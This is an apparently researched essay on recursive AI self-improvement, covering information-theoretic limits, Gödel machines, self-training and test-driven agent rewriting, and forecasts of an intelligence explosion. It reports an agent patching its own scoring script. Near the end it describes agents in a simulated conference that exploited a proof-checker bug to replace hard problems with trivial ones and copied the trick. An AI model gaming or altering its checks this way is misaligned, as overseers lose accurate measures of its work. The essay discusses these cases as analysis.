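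The example is weaker than Hall suggests. Modern science is only a few centuries old, and its progress so far would look the same if it had a ceiling far above its current level. Scientists also improve partly by building telescopes and running experiments, which give them data they could not have worked out by thinking alone.

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch makes the related argument that people are "universal explainers", who can in principle understand anything that can be explained. In his view, a more advanced mind might be faster or have more memory, but it could not have explanations that people could never understand. Hall likewise expected machines to differ from people in degree, not in kind.

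The comparison with computers supports only part of this claim. A universal computer can run any program someone gives it, and a person with enough time and paper could follow any explanation step by step, but following an explanation is a different task from finding one. If a program could reproduce a person's thinking, as Deutsch accepts, then Putnam's construction yields a sequence that this person would never learn to predict. Deutsch could reply that science doesn't work by extrapolating sequences, because he holds that explanations begin as guesses, which people then criticise. But a program that guesses and criticises is still a program, and nobody has proved that it would eventually find every true explanation.

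### What a closed system can add to itself

Like any other program, a program that rewrites itself has a defeating sequence. Without outside help, it can also add only a limited amount of information to itself.

A *closed* system is deterministic and receives no data after it starts, so anyone can reproduce its complete output after t steps from the starting program and t. Writing down t takes about log₂ t bits, plus a few to mark where the number ends. The output's description length can therefore exceed the starting program's by little more than log₂ t bits. Similarly, *Kolmogorov Complexity and Its Applications* (1990) explains that a string of n ones contains little information because a program of about log n bits can print it.

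A closed system that performs 10^18 steps a second for a century takes about 3 × 10^27 steps. Writing that number takes roughly 100 bits, about as many as a dozen letters of plain text. Apart from a small constant, the system can add no more than this to its description length. Yampolskiy reports a similar proof by Matt Mahoney, in which the description length of the nth version of a self-improving program grows no faster than log n. The description of the millionth version is therefore only about 20 bits longer than that of the first.

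Some people conclude that self-improvement is impossible. *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* quotes one such argument from Twitter, and *Complexity and Intelligence* lists the objection among the Gödel-inspired challenges to self-improving minds.

Legg's results partly support the objection, because a predictor that learns all sequences up to a given complexity must be about as complex itself. Over a million versions of itself, a closed system can therefore raise that complexity by only about 20 bits. But this limit matters little in practice, because the sequences that require a complex predictor take too long to compute.

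Description length also leaves out the work of computing. The rules of noughts and crosses fit in a few lines, and so does a program that tries every continuation of a game. That program can fill a table with the result of perfect play from each of the 5,478 positions that can arise. The table's description length is barely greater than the program's, because the program can regenerate it. But a player with the table can choose a good move without searching.

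DeepMind's AlphaZero did something similar on a far larger scale. It learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, given the rules but no human games. Finzi and colleagues point out that the rules and the learning algorithm are both simple to describe, yet the resulting networks are large and play better than people. Classical measures of information imply that AlphaZero learned almost nothing, which they regard as a fault in the measures. AlphaZero also had a perfectly reliable check, because the rules determined who had won each practice game. The check added no new facts about the world, but it ensured that every game gave AlphaZero accurate information about the consequences of the rules.

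Yampolskiy offers another argument against self-improvement. Suppose a program can't solve a problem but rewrites itself into a program that can. The rewriting was then part of how the first program solved the problem, so the first program could solve it all along, contradicting the assumption. The argument holds only if "can solve" ignores time. If a program needs a year to rewrite itself into one that answers in a second, the original can solve the problem, but only after a year. For anyone who needs many answers, the rewritten program is an improvement, although no rewrite can supply evidence that the system lacks.

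### Rewriting only after a proof

A system that rewrites itself also needs a way to tell good changes from bad ones. The strictest method is to demand a proof. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a machine that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the change is useful.

The *Gödel machine* starts with an ordinary program for acting in its environment and a second program that searches for proofs. It also has axioms that describe its hardware, its initial code, what its designers know about the environment, and its *utility*, usually its expected total reward over the rest of its life. The proof searcher looks for new code and a proof that running it now would bring higher utility than leaving the machine unchanged. When it finds both, the machine runs the code, which may replace everything, including the proof searcher.

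Suppose a machine earns 1 unit of reward per step. Rewriting its code would take 10,000 steps, during which it would earn nothing, and would raise its reward to 1.02 units per step afterwards. With a million steps left, the machine should make the rewrite, because it would earn 1,009,800 units instead of 1,000,000. With 400,000 steps left, it should keep its current code, because the rewrite would reduce its total from 400,000 units to 397,800.

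A Gödel machine must also prove that rewriting itself now is better than continuing to search, since it might find a better rewrite later. Schmidhuber concludes that every rewrite it makes is the best available, given its axioms, resources and initial search method. The machine also improves on Hutter's fastest algorithm, whose proof searcher is fixed, because it can replace a slow proof searcher if it can prove that the replacement is worthwhile.

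Gödel's incompleteness theorem limits what the machine can gain. If a formal system is consistent, includes arithmetic, and has axioms that a program can list, there are true statements it can't prove. Schmidhuber accepts that even with unlimited computing power, the machine must ignore improvements whose value it can't prove. For some artificial environments and utility functions, it would never rewrite itself. A realistic machine also misses every improvement whose proof requires more time or memory than it has.

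Legg's limit on proofs also prevents the machine from proving that a new predictor learns everything up to a high complexity. The machine might still be able to prove the weaker claim that a new predictor will earn it more reward.

Yampolskiy raises another difficulty, based on Löb's theorem. A consistent formal system of this kind can't prove that everything it proves is true. Suppose a rewrite would install a successor that uses proofs in the same system to justify its own rewrites. The machine can't prove in general that the successor's proofs will be correct, so it lacks the natural reason to trust the successor.

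People often adopt changes based on evidence, without proof that they will help. An engineer who gives a program a new search tool can measure whether it completes more tasks, even though nobody could prove in advance that it would. This is a problem for Schmidhuber's reply to worries about incompleteness, which is that people can't do much either if no proof of a change's value exists. Evidence can be misleading, though, whereas a proof is wrong only if its axioms are.

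### Would self-improving systems converge?

If self-improvement has an upper limit, systems that begin differently might all end up with the same design. Yampolskiy calls this a convergence theory, though he presents it as an intuition. He expects systems that reach the highest level of intelligence by different routes to shrink their code to run faster. Each would eventually find the smallest program with that level of ability, which would be a practical variant of AIXI. He says convergence would fail if intelligence has no upper limit, if several programs tie for the smallest, or if systems specialise in different environments.

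The weakest step in the argument is the one from speed to size. The table for noughts and crosses takes up more memory than the program that generates it, but looking up a position is much faster than searching. Legg's short program for learning sequences is far too slow to be practical. A system that needs to act quickly should therefore often choose longer code. No general method can confirm that a program is the smallest of its kind, because description length is not computable. AIXI's behaviour also depends on the reference machine, so even systems that approach AIXI may approach different agents.

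### When a model checks its own answers

Experiments on self-improvement replace proof with some kind of check. In the simplest case, the system checks its own output. A language model produces several answers, selects those it rates as good, and trains on them.

Self-improvement can work because recognising a right answer may be easier than producing one. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) formally defines a *generation–verification gap*, which is positive when the answer a checker selects from several attempts is right more often than a single attempt. The checker can be as simple as a majority vote among the model's own answers, which produced a positive gap on three of the paper's test datasets.

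Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions. On seven out of every ten it gives the right answer 60% of the time, and on the other three only 40%, so a single attempt is right 54% of the time on average. If the model answers each question many times and takes the majority answer, it gets seven out of ten right. Training on the majority answers can raise its accuracy from 54% to 70%. After that, it gives the same answer to a question every time, including a wrong answer to the other three in ten, so the gap between voting and a single attempt is zero.

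The information here comes from the model, with no outside check. As with AlphaZero, extra computation draws out consequences of what the system already contains. But the majority answer to a question can be wrong, while the rules of chess define who has won.

In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of training with several families of models and tasks. They found that the gap largely determines how much a model can improve itself, and that one version of it grows steadily with the computing power used in the model's initial training. Models given more initial training therefore have more room to improve themselves, but much of that room comes from the initial training itself.

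### When tests check the rewrites

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced Schmidhuber's proofs with tests. Their system improves a *coding agent*, which consists of a language model and the program that gives it tools and instructions. The agent can edit that program but not the model.

The system keeps an archive of agents, which starts with just one. In each round, it chooses an agent from the archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. The chosen agent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to a copy of its code. The system tests the new agent on 10 programming tasks, then on another 50 if it can still edit code, and tests the most promising agents on further tasks. Every agent that can still edit code stays in the archive, because a mediocre version may lead to a better one.

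After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a collection of real programming problems, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. The changes included adding tools for viewing and replacing parts of a file, and making several attempts before choosing the best.

In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the tasks used during the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The original agent did about equally well on both sets, so part of the larger gain was probably luck or a good fit to the selected tasks. The improvement did carry over between benchmarks, since the agent developed on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of Polyglot, about twice as many tasks as the original agent.

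Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent wrote all the changes. Its gains tapered off quickly, which suggests that better agents made better improvements. A version that kept only the latest agent also did worse, because one bad change made later progress harder.

Human-written tests supplied the outside check. A new agent either passes or fails each task, so 60 tasks give at most 60 bits of information about it, apart from the details in the logs. The code for a new editing tool takes far more than 60 bits, so most of it must have come from what the language model had already learned, while the tests showed which ideas worked.

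Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the language model limits what the system can achieve. When they ran the best SWE-bench agent with a newer model, its score rose to 59.5% without further rewriting. They leave open whether a longer run would have improved the system further. Each run on SWE-bench took about two weeks. The method for choosing agents from the archive stayed fixed.

Later systems change more of the process. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine rates an agent by its whole line of descendants, and Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while it works on a task. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes Hyperagents, in which the part that proposes improvements can also be changed.

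AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, has a narrower aim. Language models propose changes to a program that solves a given problem, and an automatic evaluator scores the results, serving as the outside check. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) notes that AlphaEvolve improves this program and leaves its own search procedure fixed. When the evaluator verifies a mathematical construction, it only works out what follows from the definitions, but when it measures how fast code runs on a chip, it also brings in information about the physical world.

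Some evidence fits Hall's idea of a threshold. *Dalek* (2026) describes an earlier system, STOP, which runs a program that improves other programs on itself. Average performance rose from round to round when the program used GPT-4 and fell when it used weaker models. A model may therefore need a certain level of ability before its rewrites help more than they harm. This is a much weaker requirement than Hall's universality, because a few successful rounds don't show that the gains can continue forever.

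*Dalek* also cites an equal-budget comparison in which automatically rewriting the code around a model did not consistently beat using more computation on each answer. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026) cites several studies in which systems improved on the tasks used to tune them but kept only part of the gain on new tasks.

### A test of whether improvement speeds up

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the most detailed recent experiments. The researchers work for Weco AI, which develops such agents. Their system, AIDE², rewrites an agent that improves code for machine learning and related tasks. Every version of the agent uses the same language model and gets the same budget, so a higher score has to come from better use of that budget.

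The agent sees public scores while it works on a task. The system then grades the agent's final solution on hidden data and accepts a rewrite only if the average hidden grade rises. The hidden data are the outside check, and they make it harder for the agent to succeed by exploiting quirks of the public scores.

In eight days, the system tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for the company's own agent, which people had developed over two years. Two other complete runs accepted only two and four rewrites. The changes included a better balance between new ideas and refinements, and much shorter prompts.

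Choosing the best of many noisy results can produce an apparent gain even if no rewrite helps. If the random error in each grade were typically 0.01, the best of 99 useless rewrites would seem better by about 0.025 on average. Srikanth and colleagues therefore tested the agents on four benchmarks that played no part in the selection. The final agent matched or beat the human-built one on all four, but the earlier version from step 47 did better than the final one on two of them.

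One of the accepted changes altered the evaluation. A scoring script had a fault that made every test crash if one failed, and the agent added a patch to prevent this. The patch was harmless, but it shows that the agent had some ability to change how it was evaluated, and an agent with that ability may also be able to weaken the evaluation.

In the main run, the human-built agent did all the rewriting, so the improved agents never improved themselves directly. Srikanth and colleagues then ran what they call an *ignition test* to see whether an improved agent would do this job better. They started from the agent accepted at step 47 and ran the process for 50 steps, three times with that agent doing the rewriting and three times with the human-built one. The average final grades were 0.780 and 0.782, respectively. The runs with the improved agent reached their final range after about 20 steps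 instead of 40, but with only three runs for each agent, they call the result inconclusive.

With the improved agent in charge, the average grade stayed in about the same range for the last 30 steps, close to where the main run had ended. We would expect this if the fixed language model and budget allowed little further improvement on these tasks. It could also be a pause before a further gain, and six runs of 50 steps aren't enough to tell which.

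*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) proposes that self-revision levels off whenever the set of changes a system can make to itself stays fixed, and can keep accelerating only if that set keeps growing. It hypothesizes that a system can enlarge the set by rewriting the code around a model, even if the model itself doesn't change. To test this, it proposes keeping the model fixed and varying only the surrounding code. Even if the hypothesis is right, a growing set of possible changes doesn't guarantee large gains, since each new change could add less than the last.

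*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) presents ELITE, which builds the next agent by reading and reasoning about code, without testing candidates on tasks. This avoids a compute-intensive step, but the choice of changes then depends on how well the language model can predict their effects. If the model repeatedly overlooks the same kind of fault, there are no test results to reveal it.

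Tests also become less informative as agents improve. A test result carries one bit of information if the agent has an even chance of passing, but only about 0.08 bits on average if it passes 99% of the time. An agent that always passes learns nothing from the result. Zhang and colleagues suggest letting the tasks develop along with the agents, which could also keep the results informative.

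## What the argument adds to forecasts of self-improving AI

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, forecast that AI would speed up the research that produces better AI until progress became infinitely fast. He based this forecast on the price of computers and the number of researchers, and did not use his theorem about prediction.

### Solomonoff's "infinity point"

Solomonoff counted the 1956 Dartmouth workshop as Milestone A and described six more.

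| Milestone | Expected timing |
|---|---|
| B: a general theory of problem solving | 1 to 50 years after 1985, more likely 2 to 25 |
| C: a machine that can usefully work on improving itself | perhaps 5 or 10 years after B |
| D: a machine that can read almost any English text and absorb most of it | perhaps 5 or 10 years after B |
| E: near-human problem solving in the fields a machine is designed for | a few years after C and D |
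| F: a capacity near that of the whole computer science community | about 10 years after E |
| G: a capacity many times that of the community | about 11 years after F |

If "a few years" means three, the more likely dates for B put Milestone G between about 2016 and 2044.

The growth model starts at Milestone F. Let c be the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines, and let x be the computing power that a dollar buys. Both equal 1 at the start. R is the rate of spending on AI computers. The model has two equations:

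dc/dt = R × x

d(ln x)/dt = A × c

The first means that the community grows faster when people spend more or when computers get cheaper. The second means that a larger community makes computers cheaper faster. Solomonoff set A to 0.1733, so that a community of constant size would double x every four years. Together the equations give

dc/dt = R + A × (c² − 1)/2.

The c² term makes growth *hyperbolic*, meaning it speeds up so much that c becomes infinite at a finite time. Exponential growth has a constant doubling time and never reaches infinity.

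For his main example, Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the computing power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985 and would cost $10,000 in 2025. Ten thousand such machines, about as many as there were computer scientists, would then cost $100 million. Spending $10 million a year from then on makes R equal to 0.1, and c becomes infinite after about 11 years, in 2036.

Most of the growth comes at the end. In this example, c takes 5.3 years to double. It reaches 10 after 9.8 years and 100 after 10.9 years, and goes from 100 to infinity in the last six weeks.

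Solomonoff didn't believe in the infinity. He wrote that when an infinity occurs in science, it usually means the equations no longer hold. He thought the critical assumption was that computing costs would keep falling exponentially, which had required a series of new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits. He had only "a faith based on performance of the past" for technologies nobody had discovered yet. But he considered a growth factor of at least 100 very likely, which was enough for Milestone G.

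A ceiling in his model matters only if it is low. If x can never exceed 1,000 times its starting value, the infinity disappears, but c reaches 100 only slightly later, after 11.3 years instead of 10.9. If x can never exceed 10 times its starting value, c takes about 104 years to reach 100.

### How the forecast has fared

Solomonoff later became more confident. An abstract in *Abstracts of Selected Publications of Ray Solomonoff* says that the singularity would begin to approach once AI played a significant part in making computer prices fall faster. He believed that researchers already understood machine learning well enough for this, and wrote, "I would be much surprised if it took as much as 20 years". The collection dates the abstract to 2003, but he presented the paper at the AI@50 conference, which *Ray Solomonoff and The New Probability* (Grace Solomonoff, 2026) places in 2006. Twenty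 years have passed since either date, and the singularity has not happened.

Slow hardware progress doesn't explain the delay. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar grew about 1.5-fold a year over six decades. At that rate, it grows about 10-million-fold in forty years, whereas Solomonoff had assumed 1,000-fold.

Current AI systems seem to have partly reached several of the milestones. Language models can read almost any English text, and they learned to do so from examples, a method Solomonoff had thought essential. Genewein and colleagues list recent work by AI systems, including hundreds of mathematical manuscripts and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. This resembles Milestone E in mathematics and programming, but they also report a fairly broad consensus that today's methods are not enough for human-level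 AI in general.

Solomonoff expected Milestone B, the general theory, to be the main bottleneck, but he allowed that something "superficially like Milestone E" might be possible without it. Today's systems came from training large networks, and researchers still have no agreed general theory of why these networks work so well.

The growth model starts only at Milestone F, so the missed date is evidence about how long the earlier milestones take and doesn't test the model's equations.

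### Whether, how high and how fast

Anyone forecasting self-improving AI has to answer three separate questions: whether progress has a ceiling, how high the ceiling is, and how fast progress approaches it. The argument that a universal learner has no upper limit concerns only the first question. A simple model of research on AI software shows how much the other two matter.

Suppose AI systems do all the research on their own software while the number of computers stays fixed. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If r is 2, efficiency doubles when cumulative effort grows by 41%. If r is 0.5, cumulative effort must quadruple for efficiency to double.

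In this model, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. Progress speeds up when r is above 1, because the extra researchers more than make up for the growing difficulty, and slows down when r is below 1. The table assumes the first doubling takes a year.

| r | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | 10 doublings | 33 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | twice as long | 1,023 years | 8.6 billion years |
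| 0.8 | 19% longer | 25 years | 1,600 years |
| 1 | the same | 10 years | 33 years |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 6.3 years | 9.0 years |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 3.3 years | 3.4 years |

If r is 2 and there is no cap, efficiency becomes infinite after 3.4 years. With a cap at 10^10 times today's efficiency, growth stops after about 33 doublings, which still take only about 3.4 years. If r is 0.5 and there is no cap, efficiency can grow forever, but the same 33 doublings take 8.6 billion years. Over the next few decades, efficiency would therefore grow far more in the capped case with r at 2 than in the uncapped case with r at 0.5.

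The height of a cap is hard to estimate from early data. In the standard S-shaped curve, growth slows in proportion to the share of the cap already reached. After ten doublings, a cap of 10^10 would have slowed growth by only one part in ten million, and a cap of 10^13 by even less. The slowdown reaches 10% only when about three doublings remain.

Growth could also slow in proportion to the number of doublings used up. The slowdown would then appear earlier, but we still couldn't work out the cap from it. After three doublings, growth would be 9% slower with a cap of 10^10 and 7% slower with a cap of 10^13. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates of progress in AI algorithms ranging from threefold to sixfold a year, so nobody could detect a difference of two percentage points.

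### Estimates of the return on research

The value of r is therefore more useful to a forecaster than a proof that no ceiling exists. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) argue from past data that if AI automates AI research, the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. A *software intelligence explosion* is a period of rapid progress from better algorithms and data that doesn't require more or better chips.

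*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives estimates of r for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning (learning from rewards). Much of the probability lies above 1, but the ranges are wide and include values below 1. The underlying data are also poor, because researchers can measure past research effort and the resulting improvement only very imperfectly. In the model above, changing r from 0.8 to 1.2 reduces the time for 33 doublings from 1,600 years to 9.

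Past data may also be a poor guide to automated research. Human researchers did the earlier work, and their numbers grew along with the computing power for their experiments. If the number of automated researchers grows while that computing power stays fixed, they may have to wait for experiments. For example, if a project takes ten weeks of thinking and ten weeks of experiments, even instant thinking would only halve its length.

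Eth and Davidson reply, in the summary of *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient too. If this continues, the ten weeks of experiments will also get shorter. This reply is reasonable for experiments that run entirely on computers, provided researchers can still learn about large systems from small or short runs.

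The experiments on self-improving agents have provided little direct evidence so far. Even the ignition test by Srikanth and colleagues was too small to measure r.

### Estimates of the distance to a ceiling

People who expect an intelligence explosion don't usually claim that progress has no ceiling. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, calls infinite progress implausible and tries to estimate where progress would end. It measures the remaining distance in *effective compute*, computing power adjusted for software efficiency. Forethought presents the essay as a rough note and has less confidence than usual in the essay's methods and conclusions.

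For software, the estimate starts from the about 10^24 operations a human brain does while learning over a lifetime. Forethought assumed that training a future GPT-6 would take 10^29. If each of the model's operations were as useful as one of the brain's, software could become 10^5 times more efficient before it matched human learning. It could also surpass the brain, because people spend little of their lives in focused study and evolution had to work within biological constraints. Forethought multiplies the estimate by between 10^4 and 10^10 to account for this, so the total range is 10^9 to 10^15, with a midpoint of 10^12.

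Better chips could add a factor of about 100 with current technology, and about 10^6 if they came close to Landauer's limit on energy use. Making more chips could add a factor of 10^5 with energy captured on Earth, and a further factor of 10^9 with all the energy the Sun emits.

| What improves | Increase in effective compute | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Software only | 10^12 | 40 |
| Software and chip technology | 10^18 | 60 |
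| Software, chip technology and chip production on Earth | 10^23 | 76 |
| The same, with all the Sun's energy | 10^32 | 106 |

The software figure is the least certain. In a comment on *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, the author says he based the part beyond the brain on asking various people how much further efficiency could improve, and he calls the estimates of the limits "especially speculative". He accepts that a wider range would be fair and would give more probability to extremely large explosions. It would presumably also give more to small ones.

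Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* uses such estimates to arrive at about a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into that time. A year of progress here means a year at the recent overall rate, which includes gains from both more computing power and better software, but the explosion would have to match that rate through software alone.

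If a year of progress multiplies effective compute by ten, as in the round figure Genewein and colleagues use, ten years multiply it by 10^10. The low end of Forethought's software range, 10^9, would rule this out, while the midpoint would leave plenty of room. Whether ten years of such progress are possible therefore depends on how high the ceiling is, and knowing that the universal predictor has no highest level doesn't help to choose between 10^9 and 10^12.

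These estimates are not independent. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* reports that it and the paper by Eth and Davidson both rely heavily on the same 2024 estimates by Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues. An error in those 2024 estimates would affect both papers.

Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* calls it "quite plausible" that AI systems would rapidly become much better once they had automated all of AI research, or at least identifies no bottleneck clearly strong enough to prevent it. It expresses more doubt that a large number of such systems could then build science-fiction technologies within a couple of years, because a shortage of skilled workers may not be the main thing holding those technologies back.

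### Universal AI as an endpoint

Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind make the most direct use of the theory in a recent forecast. They treat AIXI as the endpoint of a continuous scale of intelligence. They see training a large network to predict text, and then adding planning, as a practical version of AIXI's recipe. They conclude that there may be no fundamental theoretical obstacle to reaching superintelligence this way, but describe the arguments as neither complete nor conclusive.

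This conclusion is about whether learning has an upper limit, and the report doesn't use it to predict dates. According to the report, real systems avoid some of the computation needed to approximate AIXI by making assumptions about what they will encounter. If those assumptions later limit them, extra computing power stops helping, and researchers need a new idea.

The report describes four routes to superintelligence, which could all contribute at once. Developers could keep scaling up computing power, models and data, or find a new kind of algorithm. Large groups of AI systems could work together, as people do in companies and research institutes. AI systems could also develop better AI.

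Besides rewriting code, that last route includes writing papers, proofs and software tools that save later AI systems from repeating the work. Groups can also gain by dividing up tasks, which frees resources for further specialisation. Genewein and colleagues point out that even with any number of books, Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had also had to grow his own food.

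They then list seven things that could slow progress or stop it, each with possible remedies.

| Obstacle | Possible remedy |
|---|---|
| High-quality training data run out | Simulations, practice against other AI systems, more efficient learning |
| Demand for money, chips and energy grows too fast | Income from AI, greater efficiency, new infrastructure |
| Large neural networks turn out to be insufficient | Additions to current methods, or new ones |
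| Research gets harder as a field matures | AI researchers who choose better experiments |
| Systems trained on human ideas can't form new concepts | Learning directly from the physical world, larger groups of systems |
| Nobody can evaluate superhuman systems quickly enough | AI help with building and running evaluations |
| Governments or the public slow development down | Economic and military competition |

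The report doesn't estimate how likely any of these is to halt progress. It regards their importance as an open research question.

The obstacle about new concepts is a hypothesis by Alexander Lerchner, who co-wrote the report. According to the report, a modern language model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only scientific knowledge from before Newton, would be highly unlikely to arrive at general relativity. People had to develop the ideas of force and gravitation by observing the world, and checking a new idea against the world takes time. If AI systems face the same requirement, the speed of physical experiments could determine how fast they improve themselves.

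Evaluation is a problem because strong optimisation tends to find faults in whatever checks a system's changes. The report describes a simulated conference at which AI agents had to prove increasingly difficult mathematical conjectures. One agent discovered a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Anyone who looked only at the number of accepted proofs would have mistaken this for rapid progress. Some agents pointed out the cheating, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott.

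### Why plateaus are hard to predict

Genewein and colleagues credit Solomonoff's 1985 paper with the first discussion of hyperbolic growth from AI self-improvement. They add that in finite natural systems, obstacles usually slow growth long before it becomes infinite, which produces an S-shaped curve. Automated AI research has only just begun, and nobody knows when its growth would slow.

Forecasting is difficult partly because AI makes research faster while the remaining problems get harder. Suppose AI makes researchers 40% more productive every year. If each advance also takes 35% more work every year, the pace of progress doubles in about 20 years. If it takes 45% more work, the pace halves over the same period. After the first year, the pace differs from its starting value by less than 4% in either case, which would be hard to measure.

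The theory of description length also gives a reason to expect surprises. A predictor that can't use the shortest exact program for some data must use a simpler approximation. In general, nobody can calculate in advance how good the best approximation of a given length will be. The only way to find out is to search for such programs and run them. Genewein and colleagues therefore expect measurements to be more useful than theorems for predicting what AI will be able to do, and recommend using several forecasting models and updating them often.

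### What current trends support

The strongest trend is the growth in resources. Genewein and colleagues multiply three annual growth factors: 1.5 for computing power per dollar, 2.5 for spending, and 3 for algorithmic efficiency. The product is 11.25, which they round down to ten. Ten more years of tenfold annual growth would multiply effective compute by 10^10.

It is less clear how much more capable AI would become. Suppose effective compute grows tenfold a year. If each equal step in ability requires ten times as much effective compute, systems gain one step a year. If ability grows in proportion to effective compute, it also increases tenfold a year. Genewein and colleagues think recent benchmark results suggest that progress has been faster than steady steps, but they note that such growth can level off later.

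AI agents' time horizon, the length of software task they can complete with a 50% success rate, has also grown quickly, doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, an update from January 2026, METR estimated the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. Growth appears to have accelerated, but METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the trend has become hard to follow.

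People who expect a slowdown can point to the growth in spending that has helped drive these trends. Spending that grows 2.5-fold a year would turn a budget of $1 billion into about $9.5 trillion in ten years. If spending stopped growing and nothing else changed, effective compute would grow 4.5-fold a year instead of 11-fold. Algorithmic efficiency might also improve more slowly, because researchers need computing power to test new ideas. The past growth in time horizons coincided with exponential growth in computing power and may not continue without it.

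Research tends to get harder. Genewein and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which found that keeping up the historical rate of improvement in computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. But r can still be above 1. Eighteen times as many researchers is about four doublings of effort, while computing power per dollar grew 1.5-fold a year for forty years, which is about 23 doublings. If cumulative effort grew at a similar rate to the number of researchers, performance doubled more than five times for each doubling of effort.

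AI researchers would also be easier to multiply than human ones. At tenfold annual growth in effective compute, running 18 times as many would take about 15 months at constant cost, or somewhat longer if we exclude growth from higher spending. We can't determine r for AI software from the chip figures, though, and even a very large AI workforce would have to wait for chip factories and physical experiments.

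AI's effects could keep growing even if its ability stopped improving. Genewein and colleagues estimate conservatively that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year, even without growth in spending. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. If individual systems stopped improving near human level, developers could still run millions of them together. It is an open question whether such groups could do most research better than people, or only tasks that divide easily into parts.
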